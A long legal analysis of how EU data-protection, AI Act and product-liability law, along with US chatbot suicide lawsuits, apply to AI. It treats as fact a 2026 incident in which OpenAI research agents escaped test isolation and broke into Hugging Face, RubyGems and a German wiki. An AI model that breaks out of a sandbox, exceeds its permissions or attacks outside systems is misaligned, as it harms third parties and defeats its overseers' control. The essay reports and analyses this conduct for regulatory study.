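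Purtova objected to the GDPR attaching demanding duties to every piece of personal data, not to wide protection as such. She argued that if nearly all data are personal, nobody can comply fully, and authorities must either ignore most violations or choose a few to punish. She proposed dropping the distinction between personal and other data, and designing duties that become stricter as the danger increases. The Court of Justice has since narrowed the definition of personal data somewhat. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), it held that data with the names replaced by codes are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone.

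ChatGPT fits Purtova's description well. A model trained on much of the public internet involves personal data about a vast number of people, so the Garante could move from a leak of chat titles to questions about training methods and children's safety. The shortage of final decisions also fits her prediction, though the transfer of cases to Ireland partly explains that shortage. But however many systems the GDPR covers, its duties concern what happens to data and to the people the data describe.

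### What the GDPR requires of AI developers

A developer needs one of six legal bases to process personal data. Consent is impractical for text collected from millions of web pages, so OpenAI and others rely on legitimate interest. This basis requires that the developer's interest be lawful and genuine, that the processing be necessary for it, and that the rights of the people concerned not outweigh it. Safeguards count toward the last condition. OpenAI told the Garante that it excluded websites with large volumes of personal data, did not collect from the dark web and used software to remove personal details during later training.

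Data must also be accurate, and people can demand correction. This principle assumes a record that somebody can look up and change. A language model stores no such record of most people, and generates statements about them from patterns spread across billions of numerical values. A developer can block answers about a name, but the model still tends to generate the same false statements, and the block can also stop correct answers about someone else with that name.

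The closest thing in the GDPR to a safety review is the data protection impact assessment. Before starting any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, an organisation must describe its plans, assess the risks and choose measures to reduce them. If a high risk remains, it must consult the authority before it starts processing. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The assessment it gave the Garante was dated May 19, 2023, and the first draft was dated February 24, nearly three months after the launch. Even if done on time, the assessment would have focused on what the processing meant for people's data. Such assessments don't usually cover whether a model might deceive its developer or break out of a test.

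Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In a 2023 case, a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, about her score. SCHUFA answered that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no remedy, since the lender could not explain the score and the agency would deny having decided anything. The judgment makes it harder for the supplier of a hiring or credit system to avoid Article 22 by having a manager approve whatever the system recommends. It has little bearing on an AI agent that attacks a server, because the attack is not a decision about a particular person.

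In December 2024, at Ireland's request, the European Data Protection Board adopted Opinion 28/2024, which addresses whether the GDPR applies to AI models themselves. The Board said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if the chances of extracting those data from it and of obtaining them through ordinary questions are both insignificant. Authorities must judge this case by case. Some developers had argued that a finished model falls outside the GDPR because it contains only numbers. The Board also accepted that legitimate interest can justify training, subject to the three conditions.

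The opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. An authority may fine the developer, restrict the model's use or order the deletion of the training data. If lesser measures are not enough, it may order the deletion of the model itself. However, if the developer first makes the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, and the earlier violation does not make its later use unlawful. Deletion of a model is one of the most powerful orders available under any law in this field, but it depends on how the developer obtained and used the data, so an authority could order the deletion of a harmless model trained on unlawfully collected medical records but have no ground to act against a dangerous model trained on lawful data.

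### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing some of these rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes two changes to the GDPR that matter for AI. Data that replaces names with codes would not count as personal data for a company that cannot identify the people concerned. Under certain conditions, companies could also rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI systems. A related provision would cover sensitive data, such as health information, that enters training data incidentally. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supported both AI provisions and criticized an enforcement culture that resists any meaningful limit on what counts as personal data.

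The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has changed its position on AI training. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed a Council draft in March that dropped the new definition of personal data and the Commission's changes to Article 22. In April a second draft also rejected the new article on AI training, as reported in Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But the position member states adopted on October 21 keeps the current definition of personal data while making AI training easier, according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. *AI* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, called the result "digital expropriation" and a source of massive loopholes.

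Opinion 28/2024 already lets developers use legitimate interest, so the new rule's practical effect would depend heavily on the conditions in the final text. Companies have a fair reason to want the rule in the statute, since national authorities may apply a non-binding opinion differently. But a special provision for AI could turn the balancing test into a formality, which is a danger for everyone else. The Council must still agree with the European Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. In mid-November 2026, *Digitaler Omnibus*, from the German news site Netzpolitik, still described the changes as planned, and the existing GDPR remains in force until the two institutions agree.

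### The Hugging Face break-in as a data breach

Under the GDPR, the July 2026 break-in is mainly a question about the files the agents could read.

| Question | Answer under the GDPR |
|---|---|
| Whose interest? | People whose personal data were in the systems the agents entered |
| What triggers the law? | Processing of personal data and, for notification, a breach of their security |
| Who bears the duty? | Mainly Hugging Face, and OpenAI for any personal data it kept |
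| Before or after harm? | Both, but the duties beforehand concern the security of data |
| What must an authority show? | That personal data were involved and that someone failed to protect, report or lawfully handle them |
| What can it order? | Notification, better security, erasure, a halt to processing, fines |

If the agents exposed personal data, Hugging Face would normally have had to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours. The authority could then have asked whether Hugging Face's security was good enough, so the victim might have been the first company investigated. For personal data in customers' private datasets, Hugging Face would often be only a service provider. It would have to alert the customer, who would then have to notify the authority. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would require notifying authorities only of breaches likely to create a high risk, so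 they would receive fewer reports. It would also extend the deadline to 96 hours.

Purtova's argument suggests that some personal data were probably involved, since even a login name can identify someone. That might give an authority grounds to investigate. The Garante began with chat titles in 2023 and soon demanded documents about training. An authority could similarly ask OpenAI what its agents copied, where the copies are and why the company's safeguards failed. But its orders would have to concern the handling of data, so it could much more easily require OpenAI to erase a stolen file than to stop training agents to persist with impossible tasks.

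The GDPR would also have become relevant only after the agents reached another company. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the warning signs between May and early July exposed an outsider's personal data, so OpenAI had no reason to tell a data protection authority about them. If the agents had instead damaged a system that held no personal data, the GDPR might never have become relevant.

### Who should enforce the AI Act?

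Data protection authorities have sought a larger role under the AI Act, which requires each member state to name its own supervisors for most AI systems. In July 2024 the European Data Protection Board recommended its members for many of these roles. It argued that they already supervised AI and had the necessary independence and experience with fundamental rights. This arrangement would also let a company whose hiring software processes personal data deal with one regulator instead of two.

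Germany chose the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications, energy, post and railways, to enforce the AI Act. The agency already checks whether radio equipment on the market meets EU rules, and the Act borrows much of its structure from product safety law. It is also a single body, while data protection is split between a federal commissioner and 17 state authorities that could interpret the Act differently. The data protection authorities objected most strongly over policing, migration and justice. Article 74(8) of the Act reserves oversight of sensitive uses in these areas for data protection authorities or bodies with equivalent independence. The government's bill assigned this oversight to an independent chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur.

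Italy divided the work between its digital agency, AgID, which oversees the bodies that certify AI systems, and its national cybersecurity agency, ACN, which supervises the market. Both agencies have technical staff, and the government wanted them to promote AI as well as control it. The main objection is that an agency with a duty to develop an industry may hesitate to restrict it. Both agencies also answer to the prime minister's office. In 2024 the Garante told the government and parliament that its independence and its experience with automated decisions made it better suited to the role.

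By July 2026 the Garante was mostly negotiating details. *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), its opinion on the draft decree, approves the text on several conditions. The draft limits the Garante to the sensitive uses in Article 74(8), and the Garante wanted the power to issue guidelines on those uses. It also wanted a place in Italy's supervised testing programme whenever a project involves personal data, which it noted the AI Act requires. It complained that its budget was too small for its existing duties.

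The choice between these bodies could matter a great deal for hiring software or police face recognition. A data protection authority tends to ask whether the system should process the data at all, while a market regulator is more likely to ask whether the system meets the standards for sale. For an AI agent that breaks into other companies, a cybersecurity agency such as ACN probably has the most relevant skills. But the main supervisor of the models behind such agents under the AI Act is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models. The Italian decree leaves the AI Office's powers intact.

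## Product safety: the EU AI Act and unreleased models

The GDPR applies to AI only where personal data is involved. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems and models directly, but legislators took most of its structure from product safety law for toys, lifts and machines. Product safety law applies once a company supplies a product to the EU market. OpenAI never supplied the research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, so it is unclear whether the Act covers that model.

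### How EU product law works

The EU adopted its present approach to product safety in 1985, after years of failing to agree on detailed technical rules for each product. The legislature now sets only general safety goals, called essential requirements. For example, a toy for small children must not have parts they could choke on. European standards bodies, where industry experts do much of the work, turn these goals into tests, such as how hard a tester must pull at a teddy bear's eyes. The standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has listed one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product meeting it also meets the matching legal requirement.

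Before selling the toy, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, a documented check against the requirements, which it can often do alone. For riskier products such as lifts, or where no suitable standard exists, an independent testing company called a notified body usually has to take part. The manufacturer then signs a declaration and puts the CE marking on the product. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the product complies, though many shoppers take it for a government seal of approval.

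National market surveillance authorities check products that are already on sale. They buy samples, test them and follow up on complaints. If a product is dangerous, they can order the company to fix it, withdraw it from shops or recall it from the people who bought it. They warn other member states through an alert network.

Nearly all of these rules depend on a product being "placed on the market", which means first supplied for distribution or use in the EU. A toymaker can build a dangerous prototype in its workshop without breaking them. This is partly because the EU passes most product laws under its authority to create a single market, so the laws concern goods that enter that market.

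### The AI Act as a product law

The AI Act applies this procedure to high-risk AI systems. Some are safety components of products that already need outside checks, such as the software in a surgical robot. Others are intended for sensitive uses listed in the Act, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. Developers must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep records, make human oversight possible, and achieve adequate accuracy and cybersecurity. The system then undergoes a conformity assessment, which most developers of systems for the listed uses carry out themselves, and receives the CE marking. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026), South Korea and Vietnam also have laws that treat AI as a product.

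In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that under this design, standards bodies with no experience of fundamental rights would in effect write the rules, and companies would then quietly check their own compliance. Engineers can decide how hard a safety test should pull on a teddy bear's eyes, but how many qualified women a hiring program may wrongly reject is a political question. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also pointed out that the draft gave people harmed by an AI system no right to complain to an authority and could prevent member states from passing stricter laws of their own.

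Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit make a related criticism in *The EU AI Act* (2025). They argue that product safety law suits dangers that engineers can measure and reduce to an acceptable level, but disputes over rights usually require weighing one person's interests against another's in a particular case, which a check before sale can't do.

The best reply is that Europe already had inspectors, testing companies, standards bodies and recall powers, along with decades of guidance on what the legal terms mean. A wholly new system would have taken years to build. A law based on rights doesn't guarantee enforcement either, as the Garante found when it lost its fine against OpenAI. Legislators also addressed some of the criticism before the Act passed. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, although the authority need only take the complaint into account. Public bodies and some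 companies must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it.

Loss of control fits product safety better than discrimination does, because the main concern is physical and economic harm. But product safety still needs a reliable test, and nobody has an equivalent of the teddy bear test for whether an AI agent will obey an instruction to stop.

### The Digital Omnibus and high-risk AI

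The AI Act's rules for listed uses such as hiring were due to apply from August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The standards bodies did not finish in time, so companies would have had to comply without the standards that normally explain how. The EU therefore amended the Act in 2026 through the AI part of the Digital Omnibus. The rules for listed uses now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028.

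The Omnibus also changed the boundary between the AI Act and laws for particular sectors. The original Act applied its high-risk rules directly to AI in toys, lifts, medical devices and machinery, in addition to each product's own safety law. For cars and aircraft, it relied on the sector's own law and told the Commission to take the AI requirements into account when updating that law. The Omnibus moved machinery to this lighter arrangement. A company that makes factory robots can now avoid two overlapping assessments, but its customers' protection will depend on how well the Commission writes AI requirements into machinery law.

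For other products, the Omnibus lets the Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where a sector's law already contains similar ones. It also gives the AI Office a larger role in supervising systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a model developer's own chatbot. None of these changes settles whether the Act covers unreleased models.

### Duties for the most capable models

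The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI by its use, which works badly for a model that can write poems, screen job applicants and attack a server. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators agreed on separate duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Developers must document these models, give information about them to companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

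Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which in the AI Act means large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests designed to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity. These models need no CE marking or approval from a notified body before release.

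Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice explaining how to meet these duties, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the rest must do so another way. Soares notes that OpenAI and Anthropic signed.

The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to examine four risks for every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It lists misalignment, deception and self-replication as possible sources of loss of control. Developers may proceed with developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. On paper, the Act therefore covers loss of control, which most of the older laws leave out. The European Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*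 also lists loss of control among the risks that developers must address.

The Code also requires companies to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the controls work. The people in these roles need enough staff, money, information and computing power. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a checklist for companies, the assignment of roles is the part that most needs clarification. Assigning these roles could have mattered at OpenAI, where different teams held different pieces of the evidence before the break-in.

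### Does the Act cover a model that nobody released?

The AI Act never mentions internal deployment. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, examines the provisions that could bring it within the law or exclude it. He works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour.

#### Article 2(1): systems and models

Article 2(1) sets out whom the Act covers and treats AI systems differently from general-purpose models. A model is the trained network, while a system combines one or more models with other software, such as tools for running commands. The Act covers developers who place a system on the market or put it into service, and putting into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". If an American company gives its staff in Dublin an unreleased coding agent, it has arguably put a system into service in the EU.

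Article 2(1) also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and foreign organisations whose systems produce output used in the EU. An agent that runs only in California could be covered if colleagues in Paris use its research results. Pistillo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how courts will interpret "in the Union".

The harder problem is that Article 55 applies to models, and Article 2(1) covers general-purpose models only when a developer places them on the market. One solution is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The Act defines it as a first supply for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", and another EU regulation defines commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business. Pistillo doubts this reading because it stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and removes most of the difference between placing on the market and putting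 into service.

Pistillo finds more support in Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which says that when a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. A model is of little use inside a company without tools and permissions, so most internal deployment would qualify. He adds that the opposite reading would be strange, because the Act would then cover a company's internal use of weaker, specialised systems but not of its most capable ones.

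But the same recital excludes models used for purely internal processes if these are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines follow this distinction. Their examples of placing a model on the market, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, range from cloud services and phone apps to some internal processes. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial product might well be essential to that product, but this is much harder to argue for a model that is only taking a hacking test. The guidelines show how the Commission will apply the Act but don't bind the courts. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it.

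#### Article 3(63): the definition of a general-purpose model

Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. Read plainly, this exempts OpenAI's research model from the rules. Pistillo would again use Recital 97, under which a model is already on the market once a company has built it into a working internal system. The recital also limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, so a company that lets its legal department use an experimental model would have trouble relying on it.

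#### Article 2(6): scientific research

The Act does not apply to systems or models built and used only for scientific research and development. It doesn't define scientific research, but Recital 25 contrasts it with research aimed at a product. Pistillo looks for the boundary in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which draws a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research uses less than one tonne of a substance a year in controlled conditions, and product research includes scaling up production.

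By analogy, Pistillo would exempt small models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour safely, and models trained to study how neural networks work internally. He would not exempt a model that helps a company build its next, more capable model. This is sensible policy, but a court could instead draw its analogy from the GDPR, which describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. Much of what an AI company does before release could then be exempt.

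OpenAI's research model is hard to classify. Its tests resembled controlled conditions in that the company had tried to isolate them. But testing how well models can hack also helps a company decide what to sell and which safeguards to include.

#### Article 2(8): testing before release

Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Apollo Research, summarizing Pistillo's work, explains that the exemption covers planning, pre-training and later training, but ends with any deployment, including internal deployment.

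This provision gives OpenAI its best defence, because the break-in happened during a test. Even on Pistillo's broad reading of the Act, testing the research model was exempt unless OpenAI had already put that model to work. The exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data and check compliance. The agents reached the real world, but OpenAI intended its test to stay isolated. It would be odd for an escape to turn a laboratory test into a real-world trial, but just as odd for the failure of the isolation to make no legal difference.

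### The Commission's whole-lifecycle claim

The Commission says the existing rules are sufficient. It told Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Code of Practice takes the same approach. This rule is useful for models that eventually go on sale, because a developer cannot excuse a careless training run by saying that it had no customers yet.

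Pistillo warns against confusing when the Act's duties apply with whether the Act covers the model at all. Once a model is covered, the duties extend back to its training, but a model that never reaches the market may never be covered. The Commission's 2025 guidelines offer one way around this problem by treating everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. If OpenAI's research model shared its pre-training run with a commercial model, the AI Office could treat the research model as a version of one already on the market.

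The law firm Quinn Emanuel writes that developers must comply with Article 55 as soon as a model meets the technical conditions for systemic risk, which could happen before release. But the firm also says these duties fall on the provider, which it defines as someone who places the model on the market. Article 55 would therefore apply before release only if the developer is already a provider.

### Who is right about the break-in?

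Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that keeping a model in-house may not exempt it from the Act. She considers this especially important for AI systems that create new versions of themselves, since companies would often use such systems internally. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The opposing lawyers in The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) argue that the Act does not apply to testing because of the research exemption. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers before a model is released.

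The exemption probably applies differently to the two models. Lawyers who rely on it have the stronger case for the research model, at least until someone shows that OpenAI also used that model for ordinary work or built it from the same pre-training run as a product. GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to customers. If any of them were in the EU, the testing did not take place before release, and Article 55 should have applied throughout.

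The AI Office has its clearest authority over the model that had the smaller role. If OpenAI had run the same test with the research model alone, the damage might have been similar and the case for applying the Act much weaker.

| Question | Answer under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Whose interest? | The public, whose health, safety and fundamental rights the Act protects |
| What triggers the law? | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market; for AI systems, also putting them into service |
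| Who bears the duty? | OpenAI, as the developer |
| Before or after harm? | Both: risk assessment beforehand, incident reports afterwards |
| What must the AI Office show? | That the Act covers the model, and that OpenAI failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk, secure the model or report a serious incident |
| What can it order? | Information, access for evaluation, risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal, recall, fines |

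Unlike most breach-reporting laws, the Act places the duty on the company whose AI caused the intrusion. It also lets the authority ask how OpenAI trained and supervised its agents, even if no stolen personal data has been found.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents and evaluate, restrict, or recall models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine, and the Commission's powers extend to companies outside the EU. At the end of July, just after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents, Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the AI Office.

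The Commission first used the new powers later in August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

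*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but according to The Next Web, the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

*EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (The Next Web, December 6, 2026) says that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission also wants to know whether the agents breached any organisations based in the EU, which would make it easier to show a connection with the Union. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk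 assessment during internal research. That theory avoids the argument that the hacking test itself was exempt, but it works only if the Act covers the model.

### The RubyGems report

RubyGems is a site where programmers share packages of Ruby code. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems infiltrated it in May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. The site suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI confirmed its involvement only in September. It said the systems had used RubyGems to reach the internet for "harmless tasks" and to gather public information.

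OpenAI did not send the AI Office a formal incident report, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The spokesperson added that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv presented the lack of a report as a failure to follow the Act, but also noted that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it must be reported.

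OpenAI therefore has at least an arguable defence. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Four days without new accounts on a programming site may not qualify. The Code of Practice is stricter and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Hundreds of malicious files on a site that many programmers rely on could well count as such a breach.

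Bastians and Herbosch point out that OpenAI notified the AI Office about Hugging Face. OpenAI also filed a report after agents hijacked a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Nobody has shown that the hijacking caused measurable harm, and it is unclear which duty the report was meant to satisfy. OpenAI reported an incident with no demonstrated damage but did not report one that left another organisation with a large clean-up.

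A definition based on results suits a faulty toaster, which is usually harmless until it burns someone, but misaligned agents can give useful warnings well before anyone is hurt. OpenAI's staff had such warnings in May, and those warnings may not have met the Act's definition. A regulator that receives reports only after serious harm will miss many of the cases it could learn from with the least harm.

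### What the AI Office could order

Recall is one of product law's strongest remedies because it takes a dangerous product away from the people who have it. Nobody outside OpenAI had the research model, so there was nothing to recall and no supply to restrict. OpenAI had also stopped running the model by the time it published its report in August. If an agent had copied itself to outside servers, a recall order to its developer would not have retrieved the copies.

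Even when a model is on the market, withdrawing it may achieve little. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can say it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and now uses another. If the problem comes from how the company trains its models, the replacement may behave the same way.

Fines are more promising, because a company with large sales in Europe has a strong reason to cooperate, and a fine of 3% of global turnover would be substantial even if the dangerous model earned nothing. But a fine comes after the event, and the Commission must show that the company broke a duty that applied to the model. If the Act covers only released models, it also gives developers a reason to keep their riskiest ones in-house for longer.

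The Commission's most useful power may be its ability to require a developer to take measures to reduce systemic risk after an evaluation raises serious concern about it. Pandit wants regulators to clarify what these measures could include, and suggests cutting a model's internet access until the developer has solved the safety problem. OpenAI's agents had already got around such a restriction, so an effective order would have to specify how the company must prove that its isolation works, and perhaps what it must change in training before it runs the test again.

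## Product liability: chatbots as defective products

Under product safety law, an authority can recall a toy before any child chokes on it. Product liability law lets the family of a child who did choke sue the manufacturer for compensation. Under strict product liability, the manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful.

Since 2024, American families have sued chatbot makers under product liability law, blaming the chatbots for suicides and other deaths. The European Union has rewritten its product liability rules to cover software.

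### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app in which users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters or celebrities. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he soon became dependent on it and felt he was in love with a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*. He became withdrawn, gave up basketball and saw a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after a last exchange with the chatbot.

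That October, Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The founders had earlier developed a chatbot at Google, which refused to release it, citing the company's safety and fairness policies. In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let almost all of Garcia's claims continue (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*). Judge Anne Conway had to assume at this stage that Garcia's account was true, so she decided only whether the law would offer a remedy if Garcia could prove it.

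#### Is the app a product?

Product liability law developed around physical goods. The summary of American law that Florida follows lists a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products but does not define the word. Courts have usually refused to treat ideas or words as products. They rejected one claim that a video game had inspired a stabbing and another over *Dungeons & Dragons* books. But a Florida court treated Lyft's app as a product when a pedestrian claimed that it had distracted the driver who hit him.

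Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concern its design, but not where they concern the ideas or expressions in the conversations. The design claims include the lack of age checks and reporting tools, and the decision to give chatbots human mannerisms like stuttering. Conway reasoned that the design had made the harmful conversations possible. Courts had already taken this approach to endless feeds and other social media features, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

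In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman called the distinction "completely nonsensical" because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also argued that the lack of an age check cannot be a defect if the Constitution bars the government from requiring one. The Supreme Court weakened that argument a month after Conway's ruling, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. Goldman's broader objection works well against the claim about mannerisms, since a chatbot's stutter consists of words. It is less convincing for a reporting button, which would work the same way whatever the characters said.

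#### Is the output speech?

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive speech. Conway accepted that a company can defend its customers' rights, as a beer seller once did for young men whom Oklahoma had barred from buying its beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared their chatbots to video game characters without explaining which similarity mattered. Conway also drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had questioned whether a platform still makes an expressive choice when it leaves content moderation to a language model.

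Goldman replied that words strung together are speech by definition, and that only the speaker's identity is in doubt. The American Enterprise Institute's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticised the ruling. Goldman is right about the ordinary meaning of "speech", but Barrett's question remains, because nobody at Character Technologies chose the sentences that Sewell read. The more independently a system acts, the harder it is for the developer to present the output as its own expression. The same independence may protect a developer under computer crime law if its system breaks into a computer, because no employee intended the break-in.

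The classification changes what a plaintiff has to prove. With the app treated as a product, Garcia had to prove that a defect in it caused her son's death. If the app were only a service, strict liability would not apply and she would have to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. If the conversations were protected speech, even proof of negligence might not be enough. AI agents that attack computers should raise the speech question less often, because a command that deletes a file does damage whether or not anyone reads it.

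#### Google and the settlement

Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that the underlying model came from Google and that the app could not have run without Google's computing services. Goldman feared that any developer that lets other companies build on its model could become strictly liable for their products. Such liability would give developers a reason to check who uses their models, but they might also stop supplying smaller companies.

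No higher court reviewed the ruling. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, explains that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. FIRE thought Conway's treatment of the First Amendment was cursory. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the case, leaving 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the lawsuit. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the companies also settled with other families "in principle". *Garcia* therefore produced only a preliminary ruling from one trial judge, which other courts need not follow.

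### Raine v. OpenAI and the problem of proof

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after the suicide of their son Adam, who had used ChatGPT. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), alleges design defects and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The negligence claims could survive even if a court decides that ChatGPT is not a product.

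A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan, so every copy has it. In California, a plaintiff can establish one by showing that the product is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or that the dangers of its design outweigh the benefits. The second test often involves comparing the product with a safer alternative, and the Raines say OpenAI already had one. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that the company used blocking technology on requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm.

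A failure-to-warn claim concerns missing information. Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off Character.AI if she had known the dangers. The defendants argued that she also had to show that she habitually read warnings or monitored his use of technology, but Conway found no authority for that requirement.

Product warnings do little to protect bystanders. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Fortune (2025) reported that her heirs are suing OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. A warning to Soelberg might never have reached his mother, so her heirs have more to gain from a claim about defective design than from one about inadequate warnings. American product liability law has long covered foreseeable bystanders, and someone harmed by another company's AI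 agent would similarly be a bystander.

Causation is often the hardest part to prove. A plaintiff must usually show that the harm would not have happened without the defect and was a foreseeable result of it. Defendants can answer that suicide and murder are a person's own decisions. OpenAI is making a related argument in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

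The Raines have tried to anticipate this defence. According to another Fortune (2025) report, they allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations were but did not end them. If the Raines can prove this, OpenAI's monitoring will be strong evidence against the company. That could discourage other companies from monitoring at all, unless courts also hold them responsible for dangers they should have noticed.

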